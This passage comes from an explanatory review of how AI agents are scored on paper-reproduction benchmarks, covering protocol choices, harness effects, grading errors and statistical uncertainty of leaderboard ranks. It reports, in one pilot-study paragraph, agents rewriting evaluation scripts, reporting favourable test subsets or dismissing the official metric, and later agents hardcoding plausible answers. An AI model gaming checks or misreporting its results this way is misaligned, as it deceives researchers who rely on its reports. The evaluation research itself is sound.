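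| DART-Eval, rank correlation | 0.515 | 0.544 | Training of all weights instead of a small add-on |
| GEO-Bench-2, mean IoU | 43.10 | 45.90 | New training code, since the authors had released only data |
| GTPBD, mean IoU | 57.16 | 69.87 | Test images from five countries missing |

Only CarbonGlobe's original protocol was clearly flawed, since it used the test set to choose checkpoints. When the researchers stopped doing this and held out 10% of the training data, the error rose by 5.8%. The new model had less data to train on, so the figures don't show how much choosing checkpoints on the test set had improved the original result. On another benchmark, UniSite, holding out 10% of the training data barely changed the score (38.35 before, 38.30 after).

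MassSpecGym used a legitimate protocol, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Zhong and colleagues instead chose the one with the most correct answers on validation data, which raised the same method's score by 1.5 points. For DART-Eval, the researchers had more GPU memory than the paper's method needed, so they trained all 494 million weights. That gives later agents a stronger baseline to beat, but it no longer reproduces the paper's method.

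The explanation for GTPBD, a test of outlining terraced fields in aerial images, doesn't fit its numbers. Zhong and colleagues say that the missing images are the hardest ones, and that leaving them out raised the score by roughly ten points. The table shows a rise of 12.7. The test set is still 89.8% complete, so even if the model scored zero on every missing image, an average over all images would be

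0.898 × 69.87 + 0.102 × 0 ≈ 62.7,

well above the paper's 57.16. On this calculation, the missing images could account for at most 7.1 points. Pooling the pixels of all images before computing the IoU leaves more room. With two equally common classes, the score could fall to 58.6, but only if the model got every pixel in the missing images wrong. Something else probably helped. The most likely candidate is the training program, which Zhong and colleagues had to write themselves because the authors had released only evaluation code.

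These changes affect how large the agents' improvements appear. On CarbonGlobe, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the error to 0.515, an improvement of 14.7% on the reproduced baseline but 9.8% on the published one. On GTPBD it scored 73.41, 5.1% above the reproduced baseline and 28% above the published one. The reproduced baseline gives the fairer comparison in both cases, because the agent's model and the baseline were evaluated on the same test. On ATAT, a benchmark for classifying astronomical events, the agent's score of 83.47 was above the reproduced baseline of 82.79 but below the published 83.50.

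### The case for the paper's own protocol

A paper claims that a method reached a certain number under certain conditions, so an agent that changes those conditions, even sensibly, tests a different claim. If an agent corrects the data split of a chest-scan paper and misses the published score, the cause may be the paper's split or a bug in the agent's code. Ivchenko could attribute most of such a drop to the split because the same network had run on both versions of the split.

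Letting agents decide which protocols need repair is also risky. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 12 tasks with the original repositories, and in five of them the agents manipulated the evaluation. For example, agents reported only a favourable part of the test set, declared the official metric wrong, or rewrote the evaluation script. An agent that invents a convenient metric may give the same explanation as one that honestly corrects a bad metric. After the researchers set the protocols in advance and moved the test data out of the agents' reach, their audits found no manipulation.

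### The case for a standard protocol

Most readers of a paper want to know whether its method is better than the alternatives. A result inflated by test data doesn't help them, even if an agent can reproduce it perfectly. Even sound protocols make results hard to compare when each paper uses its own. For example, a new method for MassSpecGym might score 16.0 with its checkpoint chosen by correct answers. That would look like a clear advance over the published 14.64, but the old method scores 16.14 when its checkpoint is chosen the same way.

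Something like this may have happened across whole fields. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2019 study of recommender systems (programs that suggest products or films), in which Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach found less progress than the papers had reported. Testing each paper under its own protocol could have confirmed every number without revealing this.

Rewarding agents for following a bad protocol could also teach them bad habits. Developers now train agents on reproduction tasks, as Falck and colleagues did with Faraday. If a task's target depends on choosing checkpoints by test score, training rewards the agent for choosing them that way.

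Adopting a new standard protocol makes results harder to compare with older ones. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) built common software for several tests in which a language model compares chatbots' answers. They kept the original questions but asked the judge for two numerical scores instead of a verdict, and they note that the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with the tests' published leaderboards. Comparing ten methods under a new standard therefore requires measuring all ten again. The standard may also favour some methods, for instance if it fixes a training length that is too short for one of them.

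### Reporting both numbers

The two positions answer different questions, so an agent could do both jobs in order. It would match the paper under the paper's own protocol, then measure again under the standard one, and report both numbers. If P is the published result, R the reproduction under the paper's protocol and S the result under the standard protocol, then

S − P = (R − P) + (S − R).

The first bracket is the reproduction error, and the second is the effect of changing the protocol. For CarbonGlobe, S − P is 0.033, but Zhong and colleagues don't report R, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from each.

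The order matters because if R misses the target, a low S might mean either that the method is weak or that the agent built it wrongly. In Singh's tests, LeWorldModel's released weights scored low on distant goals, and this was informative because the same weights had done well with the released settings.

When a flaw affects only the measurement, producing the extra number takes very little compute. The agent trains the photograph classifier once and saves twenty checkpoints. A separate program, which the agent can't read, scores all of them on the test set, so the agent never has to look at the test data. The program reports the highest test score as R and the test score of the checkpoint that did best on validation data as S. If the paper's 79.4% came from the best test score, the report might give R as 79.2% and S as 78.3%. A reader would learn that the published number is reproducible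 and that about a point of it comes from choosing the checkpoint by its test score.

Changing the training data takes more compute because the agent has to repeat the training. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that RECLAIM's total computing budget would just cover running every experiment twice. The budgets for the largest papers would not, since one run of such a paper's experiments needs more than half of its budget on average.

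The proposal works best when the paper's protocol is complete but flawed. If the paper omits a detail, R depends partly on guesses, which the report has to list. If the paper and its code disagree, there may be two versions of R. If the hardware can't run the experiment, the agent can't produce either number. It can only run a smaller experiment and label it as such.

S also has no published value to match, so benchmark builders would have to produce a reference before they could grade it, as Zhong and colleagues did for their baselines. If they keep that reference private, an agent can't adjust its guesses until S matches it, as it can with R and the paper's published value. A benchmark that adopts the proposal should therefore base its reproduction score on R and use S for comparing methods. An average of the two would measure neither how well an agent reproduced the paper nor how the methods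 compare.

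## Why scores on the same reproduction benchmark do not line up

An agent's benchmark score depends on the evaluation protocol. Between April 2025 and August 2026, developers published PaperBench scores ranging from 2.6% to 93.0%. Better models account for much of that range, but developers also used different benchmark variants, harnesses, judges and sets of papers, and often didn't report which ones they used.

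### A harness that reversed the order of two models

The best evidence that the harness affects scores comes from the original tests in 2025, because Starace and colleagues changed the harness while keeping the papers, rubrics and judge the same. With the BasicAgent harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. The logs showed that every model except Claude often stopped early because it treated the work as finished or met a problem it couldn't solve. The team therefore wrote IterativeAgent, which keeps the model running until the time limit and prompts it to work in small steps. With this harness, o1's score rose to 24.4% and o3-mini's rose from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%.

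With the new harness, o1 went from 7.8 points behind Claude to 8.3 points ahead. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, since none of the four standard errors was above 0.8 points. The models didn't benefit equally from the new harness, which fixed a weakness that o1 had and Claude mostly lacked. Starace and colleagues also think its prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and they suspect that Claude could beat o1 if BasicAgent were changed only to block early stopping. They didn't test this, so the four scores don't show which model is better at reproducing papers.

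Extending o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours in IterativeAgent raised its score by only 1.6 points, to 26.0%, whereas changing the harness raised it by 11.2 points. A longer limit helps only if the agent can still make progress, and o1 improved little after the first hour. Newer agents that can work productively for days would probably gain more.

### Where 63.5% and 93.0% come from

LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists only one model on its PaperBench leaderboard, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with 63.5%. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max "hits 93" on PaperBench. Compared with the 21.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in 2025, these numbers suggest that agents have become three or four times better at reproducing papers.

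Both scores are for Code-Dev, the variant that grades only the code, so neither model had to produce experimental results. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), labels the row "PaperBench (CodeDev)". Alibaba's Qwen team labels it "PaperBench" in its model card from August 2026, but a note below the table gives the variant. LLM Stats nevertheless describes the benchmark as covering experiments and the reproduction of results. The closest comparison from 2025 is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, but that score came from a different harness and judge than Qwen's.

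LLM Stats also calls Kimi K2.5 the leader, although Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, reports higher scores for Claude Opus 4.5 (72.9%) and GPT-5.2 (63.7%). The website took only the Kimi K2.5 score from Moonshot's report.

OpenAI uses another version in its December 2025 system cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. It tests the ten papers, out of 20, that need less than 10 GB of external data, and it doesn't let the agent browse the web. The accompanying text compares the models with each other instead of giving their scores.

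The table shows what each source reports about its tests. The general setup of the April 2025 side experiments is assumed to be the same as that of the main ones.

| Source and date | Models and scores | Variant | Papers | Harness | Judge | Time limit | Compute | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) 21.0%, o1 13.2%, DeepSeek-R1 6.0%, GPT-4o 4.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2%, o3-mini 2.6% | Full | 20 | BasicAgent | o3-mini | 12 h | One A10 GPU | 3 |
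| Same | o1 24.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) 16.1%, o3-mini 8.5% | Full | 20 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 12 h | One A10 GPU | 3 |
| Same | o1 26.0% | Full | 20 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 36 h | One A10 GPU | 3 |
| Same | o1 43.4% | Code-Dev | 20 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 12 h | One A10 GPU | 3 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | GPT-5.2, one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not stated | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
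| OpenAI, December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, above both of those models | Not stated | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 72.9%, GPT-5.2 63.7%, Kimi K2.5 63.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 47.1% | Code-Dev | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| Qwen, August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max 93.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5%, Claude Fable 5 88.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 80.3%, Qwen3.7-Max 64.8% | Code-Dev | Not stated | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | Not stated | 3 |

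Cost is probably one reason for the variety. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour run with o1 cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for one pass over the 20 papers, plus $1,320 for grading. Code-Dev needs no GPU, and grading it costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, so a developer reporting scores on many benchmarks has good reason to choose it.

### What the rows have in common

The safest comparisons are between models in the same row. Qwen3.8-Max scored 28.2 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max with the same harness, judge and time limit, which is good evidence that the newer model writes better code from papers. Its 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain because Qwen gives no standard errors, although those in the 2025 tests were below one point with three runs. Qwen also notes that its results for Fable 5 "may involve fallbacks", which presumably means another model may have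 handled some requests.

Even scores in the same row can come from different protocols. Moonshot AI puts an asterisk on the scores it measured itself and takes the others from public sources. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have asterisks, but DeepSeek-V3.2's 47.1% doesn't. If Moonshot AI followed its own rule, that score comes from someone else's test, which may have used a different harness, judge or number of runs.

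Scores from different rows are much harder to compare. Kimi K2.5's 63.5% and Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% are both Code-Dev scores, but no model appears in both rows, so the 29.5-point difference could come from the models, the harnesses, the judges or any mixture. If Qwen had also tested Claude Opus 4.5, for example, and got 85% instead of 72.9%, readers would know that its setup gave higher scores, at least for that model. The NanoGPT speedrun's organizers made this kind of comparison possible when they timed record 21 again under the new rules.

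The harness alone could explain much of the difference in scores. Hu and colleagues got 73.7% on Code-Dev with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReproAgent, slightly more than Moonshot AI reports for Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same generation. Harness developers often use Code-Dev to show gains from their harnesses. *Paper2Code* (2025), for instance, compares its own system for turning papers into code with BasicAgent and IterativeAgent.

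Qwen's judge is newer than o3-mini and may well be better, but its model card doesn't report how often Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with human graders. Suppose a submission meets 91% of the code requirements. A judge that passes every sound leaf and also a quarter of the faulty ones would report

0.91 + 0.09 × 0.25 ≈ 93%,

while a judge that fails a tenth of the sound leaves and all the faulty ones would report

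0.91 × 0.90 ≈ 82%.

That 11-point difference is larger than Qwen3.8-Max's lead over either GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. It matters a great deal when someone compares 93.0% with a score from another judge, but less within Qwen's row, where the same judge graded every model.

### Why a Code-Dev score cannot be converted into a full score

Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results on both variants. In percentages, it is

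full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5,

with a correlation of r = 0.48. It is tempting to apply this to Qwen3.8-Max, which gives a full score of 47%.

For o1's own average of 43.4%, the formula gives 24.5%, almost exactly the measured 24.4%. But this doesn't test the formula, because a line fitted by the usual method always passes through the average of its data. The slope is less trustworthy. For such a line, it equals

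r × (spread of full scores / spread of Code-Dev scores).

A slope of 0.45 with r = 0.48 means the two sets of scores had almost equal spreads (0.45 / 0.48 ≈ 0.94), so the line is flat because the correlation is weak. Part of that weakness is probably random, given how much o1's scores varied between attempts on the same paper. The formula is a reasonable way to guess another o1 result, but not very precise. Knowing the Code-Dev score reduces the typical error of the guess by only 12%, since √(1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.88.

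It doesn't work for much stronger agents. Claude's scores by leaf type in 2025 imply that code leaves carry about 57% of the total weight. A submission that passed 93% of them would therefore get

0.57 × 93% ≈ 53%

even if none of its code ran. If everything also ran and matched the paper, it would get about 96%. The formula's 47% is below this entire range. The range itself is rough, because the weights differ between papers and an agent that has to run experiments may have less time to write code. It still shows how little a Code-Dev score reveals about the part of the benchmark that it leaves out.

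The relation between the two scores also differs between models. In BasicAgent, Claude earned far more credit than o1 for writing code but less for running it. A formula fitted to o1's scores therefore doesn't fit Claude's, and nobody has published a formula for the models of 2026.

### Ten papers instead of twenty

OpenAI chose its ten papers by the size of their data, and they may differ in difficulty from the other ten. If an agent averaged 50% on the ten chosen papers and 30% on the rest, it would score 50% in OpenAI's test and 40% on the whole benchmark. Experiments with little data may be easier to finish, but the papers could be harder in other ways, so a score on the ten could be higher or lower than a score on the whole benchmark.

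A smaller set also makes each paper count for more. GPT-5.2 finished one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a gap that a ten-point change on a single paper would produce. OpenAI describes its measure as "pass@1", which normally means that each attempt counts by itself, rather than only the best of several, but the term doesn't specify how many attempts were averaged. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex card, a hacking test uses pass@1 over three attempts, but the PaperBench entry gives no number.

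OpenAI's ban on browsing, which isn't part of the original rules, can affect scores in both directions. An agent without web access can't look up how a software package works, but it also can't find somebody else's reproduction of the paper.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, also differs between scores. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2-Codex at "Extra High" effort, while the GPT-5.2 card lists "high". GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher, but some of that gain may come from the extra thinking unless OpenAI also reran GPT-5.2 at the higher setting. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves of performance at several effort levels. It also warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in earlier cards.

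### Similar names for different tests

In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks in PaperBenchX. Anyone who mistook this for a PaperBench score would conclude that GPT-6 Astra was worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in 2025.

PaperBenchX comes from UniPat AI, not OpenAI, and shares no tasks with PaperBench. Its 93 tasks cover 12 research areas, including photonics, chemistry, materials and robotics. The agent receives a paper, a description of what to reproduce, and a computer with the field's own simulation software. Depending on the task, the agent has between 4 and 24 hours, with a median of 7. The graders then delete all its output, disconnect the network and run its program again. They check the new output against a rubric, partly with programs and partly with a language model. The rubrics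 contain 3,168 items in total, or about 34 per task, compared with an average of 416 rubric items (leaves) per paper in PaperBench.

The scores are also calculated differently. GPT-6 Astra's 13.98% is the share of tasks (13 of 93) on which it got nearly everything right, whereas PaperBench's main score is an average of partial scores.

PaperBenchX also gives partial credit, and those scores are much higher. Across the ten combinations of model and harness that UniPat AI tested, agents averaged 62.7% for setting up the scientific model, 61.8% for running it and 42.8% for checking the result. Agents often built and ran a plausible simulation but couldn't show that its result was right. For example, an agent can get the published number from a calculation that hasn't converged. These averages cover all ten combinations, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 13.98%, but they show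 that a low rate of full reproduction doesn't mean the agents achieved little.

UniPat AI has released 12 of the 93 tasks and keeps the rest private. Other teams can run the public tasks, but each one is then worth 8.3 points, and the result will not be comparable with a score on the full set.

Other task sets also have names based on PaperBench. OpenAI calls its ten-paper subset "Paperbench-10", and the data company Snorkel AI (2026) offers PaperBench+, a set of harder tasks written by its own experts. PaperBench+ includes none of the original 20 papers.

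### How one model went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

In late 2025, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the Hard level of CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% in a week, although the model stayed the same. At this level, agents get a paper's code but have to install and run it themselves. The researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models under standard conditions, had published the 42% score after testing the model in their CORE-Agent harness. Kapoor explained the change on December 3 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

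Opus 4.5 solved 15, 19 or 35 of the same 45 tasks on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, depending on the harness. It solved 35 (78%) when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The leaderboard lists the cost of that run as $87, compared with $169 for the run that solved 19 (42%). The leaderboard's page on Opus 4.5 lists the lowest score, 15 tasks (33%), for a third harness designed for many different benchmarks.

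Claude Code didn't help every model:

| CORE-Bench Hard, December 2025 | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of these models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Each figure comes from one run, so the drop for Opus 4.1, which was four tasks, could be chance. The rise for Opus 4.5 was 16 tasks, far too many to be chance. Kapoor wasn't sure of the cause but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may also have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

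The rest of the increase came from correcting the grading. When a paper's code gave exactly the same number in all three reference runs, CORE-Bench's prediction interval shrank to a single point, so a correct answer that differed in the last decimal place counted as wrong. Other questions were ambiguous, and the automatic grader rejected answers based on reasonable readings of them. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight such tasks by hand and accepted them all. It also removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

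Opus 4.5's score rose from 35 to 42 of 44 tasks, or 95.5%. The team accepted eight answers by hand, but the score rose by only seven, perhaps because one of the eight had already counted as correct.

Nobody noticed most of these errors while agents were weak. If nine of 45 tasks can't be passed, an agent that would otherwise solve 20% of the tasks loses about 4 points, while one that would solve 95% loses about 19. The errors therefore barely affected scores in 2024 but capped the best agents of late 2025 at 80%, just above Opus 4.5's 78%.

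The corrected score isn't comparable with the others on the leaderboard, because the team regraded only Opus 4.5's answers. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code still has its original 62%, although it may have lost points on the same tasks. Checking only rejected answers can raise a score but not lower it. Some accepted answers may also have been too easy to get, because of the shortcuts that Nadgir and colleagues later found.

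The progress on CORE-Bench that Anthropic cites reflects changes in the harness and grading as well as the model. The best agent of 2024 scored 21% in CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the same harness. Switching Opus 4.5 to Claude Code added 36 points, and the new grading added 18. The model may have contributed more than 21 of the 74 points gained since 2024, because Claude Code might not have helped GPT-4o, the main model behind the 2024 score. Separating the effects of the model and the harness would require running GPT-4o in Claude Code as well and grading its answers by the corrected rules.

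## What a leaderboard rank can show and what must be disclosed

A leaderboard rank estimates how well a model and harness together perform on a sample of tasks, as measured by one grader. Changing the harness, tasks or grader can change the ranking. Most research on these effects covers software repair, web browsing and customer service, because few reproduction benchmarks have tested enough agents to study them. The statistical principles apply to any benchmark, but harness effects may be larger or smaller in paper reproduction.

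### What a rank estimates

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed public results from several such benchmarks. On a set of web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of four agents when experts graded them, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini did. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix 500 problems from 12 software projects. Scores changed by up to 12 points when each project, rather than each problem, was given equal weight. In a customer-service test, scores rose by 17.7 to 20.4 points when one success in four attempts was enough.

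The harness and the grader can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection test on which Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8, because the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the data. The grader mainly checked the form of the output and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the team left the harness's work to the models and compared their data with the true records, eight models scored between 0 and 0.97 out of 1. A reproduction harness that installed the software and chose the data split would likewise give the agent credit for work the model hadn't done.

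### Few papers and few runs

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of the 34 papers in RECLAIM's Run tier, or 41%. An approximate 95% interval for a success rate p on n papers is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.41 ± 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 34) ≈ 0.41 ± 0.17,

or about 25% to 58%. Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced nine of the same papers, which gives an interval of 12% to 41%.

The overlap alone doesn't settle whether one agent is better. Both attempted the same papers, so a paired comparison may detect a difference that the separate intervals miss. McNemar's test looks only at papers on which exactly one of the two agents succeeded. DeepSeek's five-paper lead is most convincing if Muse Spark succeeded on no paper that DeepSeek failed. Even then, two equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result with a probability of

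2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06,

which is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. These 34 papers therefore can't put the two agents in order, whichever papers each one reproduced.

The same is true of their totals over all 100 papers, 27 and 23. But DeepSeek's lead over Qwen3.6-27B, which reproduced 13 papers, passes the test even in the least favourable case, where the two agents never succeeded on the same paper (p ≈ 0.04, not corrected for comparing several pairs).

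An agent's score is uncertain for two reasons. The agent might do better or worse on another run, and the benchmark might have included easier or harder papers. With n papers and k runs of each, the standard error is

√(B / n + W / (n × k)),

where B is the variance in the agent's true success rate from paper to paper, and W is the average variance between runs on a single paper. For single pass-or-fail attempts, B and W add up to p(1 − p), which is about 0.24 here. RECLAIM has only one run per paper, so nobody knows how the 0.24 divides. If B were 0.16 and W were 0.08, the standard errors would be:

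| Papers | Runs per paper | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1 | 34 | 8.4 |
| 34 | 3 | 102 | 7.4 |
| 34 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.9 |
| 102 | 1 | 102 | 4.9 |

For the same number of attempts, new papers reduce uncertainty more than repeated runs do. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how erratic an agent is. They are also the only way to reduce uncertainty about how well the agent does on these 34 papers alone, because B then drops out of the formula. The standard errors below one point in the 2025 PaperBench tests probably cover only repeated runs, since 20 papers of uneven difficulty would give a larger figure. If so, they are good evidence about those 20 papers but weak evidence about others.

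Close agents are hard to separate on larger benchmarks too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the paired test to SWE-bench Verified and could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. The top two agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. All of the top ten solved the same 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so they differed only on the remaining 164. At this rate of disagreement, separating a typical pair of neighbours in the top ten would take about 26,000 tasks.

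The test did much better on a version of SWE-bench with 2,294 tasks, where it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. That version has more tasks, but its entries also differ far more in ability, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%. As a rough guide for agents tested on separate samples, Liu and colleagues calculate that a comparison on 100 tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 17 points, and one on 500 tasks a difference of about 8. If both agents are tested on the same tasks, these figures change depending on how often one agent solves a task that the other fails.

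One proposal is to publish tiers of agents instead of strict ranks. Its rule divides the top thirty agents into three tiers, or two with a stricter correction for testing many pairs. Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, because the test may have had too few tasks to detect a difference.

### How much the harness matters

Liu and colleagues also looked at models submitted to SWE-bench Verified with more than one harness. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 points, while the top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine harnesses it ran in.

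These software-repair results are observational, so the harness may not have caused the entire gap. Teams chose their own models and harnesses and put in different amounts of work. When a team later resubmitted the same model in the same harness, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points.

Controlled tests remove much of this doubt. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in the same four harnesses on three sets of command-line and office tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness. In PI, a much simpler harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

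Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, so the models' true order may not have changed. But the gap between them changed by 24 tasks (38 points), about three standard errors, so the harness clearly affected them differently.

Judging from the logs, one reason is that PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent until the attempt runs out of time. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. OpenHands has a different weakness. It ends an attempt when the agent repeats the same failing action several times in a row. This stopped 55 attempts, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept repeating an incomplete edit command. Time limits could matter even more in paper reproduction, where a training run may take hours and a harness has to distinguish a slow command from a stuck one.

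Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make a stronger claim, that for similar models on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, with two runs each:

| Success rate | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
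| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. A large ratio was likely because the team had chosen models with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard and had designed the harnesses to range from bare to elaborate. They also report that in six of nine comparisons, the order of the two models reversed when the harness changed. Six is the most this design allows, but if three equally good models were ordered by chance in each harness, six reversals would occur almost half the time. The table is good evidence that a better harness raises scores, but poor evidence that changing the harness reorders these three models.

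A larger experiment on office and software tasks, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects for most models. Ten models each attempted 274 tasks in seven harnesses. For nine of them, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another.

### Why ranks can look stable

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to contradict this, because it found that ranks hold up well when the harness changes. It covers eight benchmarks, including CORE-Bench Hard, though most consist of software, web and tool-use tasks. Ndzomga used results on some of the tasks to predict each agent's score on all of them, then tested the predictions in five ways, including on agents with an unfamiliar harness and on agents that entered the leaderboard later.

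With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The predicted scores were much less reliable, explaining 90% of the variation in actual scores in the easiest check but 54% in the hardest. Ranks are more robust because an error that raises every agent's predicted score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

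But each agent in this study is a model paired with the same harness throughout. The study tests whether a subset of the tasks ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark. It doesn't test whether a model would keep its rank in a different harness, so its findings are compatible with large harness effects. The correlations are also somewhat inflated because the full score includes the selected tasks.

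*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of stability on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which again consist mainly of software, web and tool-use tasks. Its reliability measure runs from 0 (the ranking is all noise) to 1 (no noise). Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. The leaderboard was therefore a good guide to which combination to use, but often a poor guide to which model was better.

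For a ranking of models, the measure is

M / (M + T / n + H / h + E / (n × h)),

where n is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. M is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models. T and H are the variances that arise because some models suit certain tasks or harnesses better than others do, and E is everything left over. More tasks shrink T and E but leave H untouched.

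Suppose M is 1, T is 2, H is 0.5 and E is 3.3. With 40 tasks and one harness, the reliability is 0.61. Increasing the number of tasks to 400 raises it only to 0.66, while running the original 40 tasks in four harnesses raises it to 0.84 with fewer than half as many attempts. The pattern was similar on the real benchmarks, where Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of any model ranking by less than 0.10. More tasks help most when models differ mainly in which tasks they can do.

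Of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard had the best agreement between harnesses, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the plausible range was wide (0.63 to 0.95). Its leaderboard includes 34 models or model settings, from very weak to very strong, so harnesses can agree about most of them and still disagree about models close together. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, beat Opus 4.5 in one harness and lost to it in another. A rank is therefore fairly safe evidence of a large difference between models, but not of the small differences that developers usually advertise.

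### What better comparisons would cost

A benchmark's organizers can run every model in one locked harness, run each model in several harnesses, or find the best harness for each model. Starace and colleagues' 2025 estimates put one pass over PaperBench's 20 papers with o1 at $9,320, including grading. According to Ndzomga, a typical CORE-Bench Hard run costs $66. For ten models with three runs each, the rough totals are:

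| Method | What it shows | PaperBench | CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One locked harness | How models compare in that harness | $280,000 | $2,000 |
| Four harnesses per model | How models compare in general, and how much the harness matters | $1.1 million | $7,900 |
| Best of four harnesses for each model | What each model can do in a suitable harness | $650,000 | $4,600 |

The last row includes one trial run of every combination on a separate, equally large set of papers. Picking the best harness on the same papers used for the reported score biases that score upward, just as picking the best checkpoint on the test set does. If four harnesses were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 8.4 points, the highest score would overstate the true rate by almost 9 points on average.

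Yao and colleagues kept the choice separate in this way. On their office and software tasks, giving each model its own best harness instead of one shared harness raised the share of perfect results by only 2.5 to 2.7 points and hardly changed average scores. Most organizers would probably not pay for more than twice as many runs to gain so little, but an individual model can gain much more than the average. Opus 4.5, for example, gained 36 points on CORE-Bench from a change of harness.

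Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a smaller minimum of two models in two harnesses. A PaperBench developer could test every model in one harness and retest only those with the closest scores in another, which would show whether the order of those models depends on the first harness.

Sharing results also saves money. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) built common software that can run any harness on nine benchmarks and records what each attempt costs. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models for about $40,000 and published all the logs. Other researchers can reanalyse these results without paying to repeat the runs, as Hardy and Ndzomga did.

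Other problems were also visible in the logs but not in the scores. On CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible answers into their code instead of computing them. One customer-service harness contained examples from the test, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs.

The leaderboard usually has one run per combination and two or three harnesses per benchmark, so repeats and more harnesses are still needed. On CORE-Bench Hard, the purpose-built CORE-Agent beat a general harness in 9 of 12 comparisons, so a leaderboard with only the general harness would have underestimated most of the models.

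### Whether a locked harness is fair

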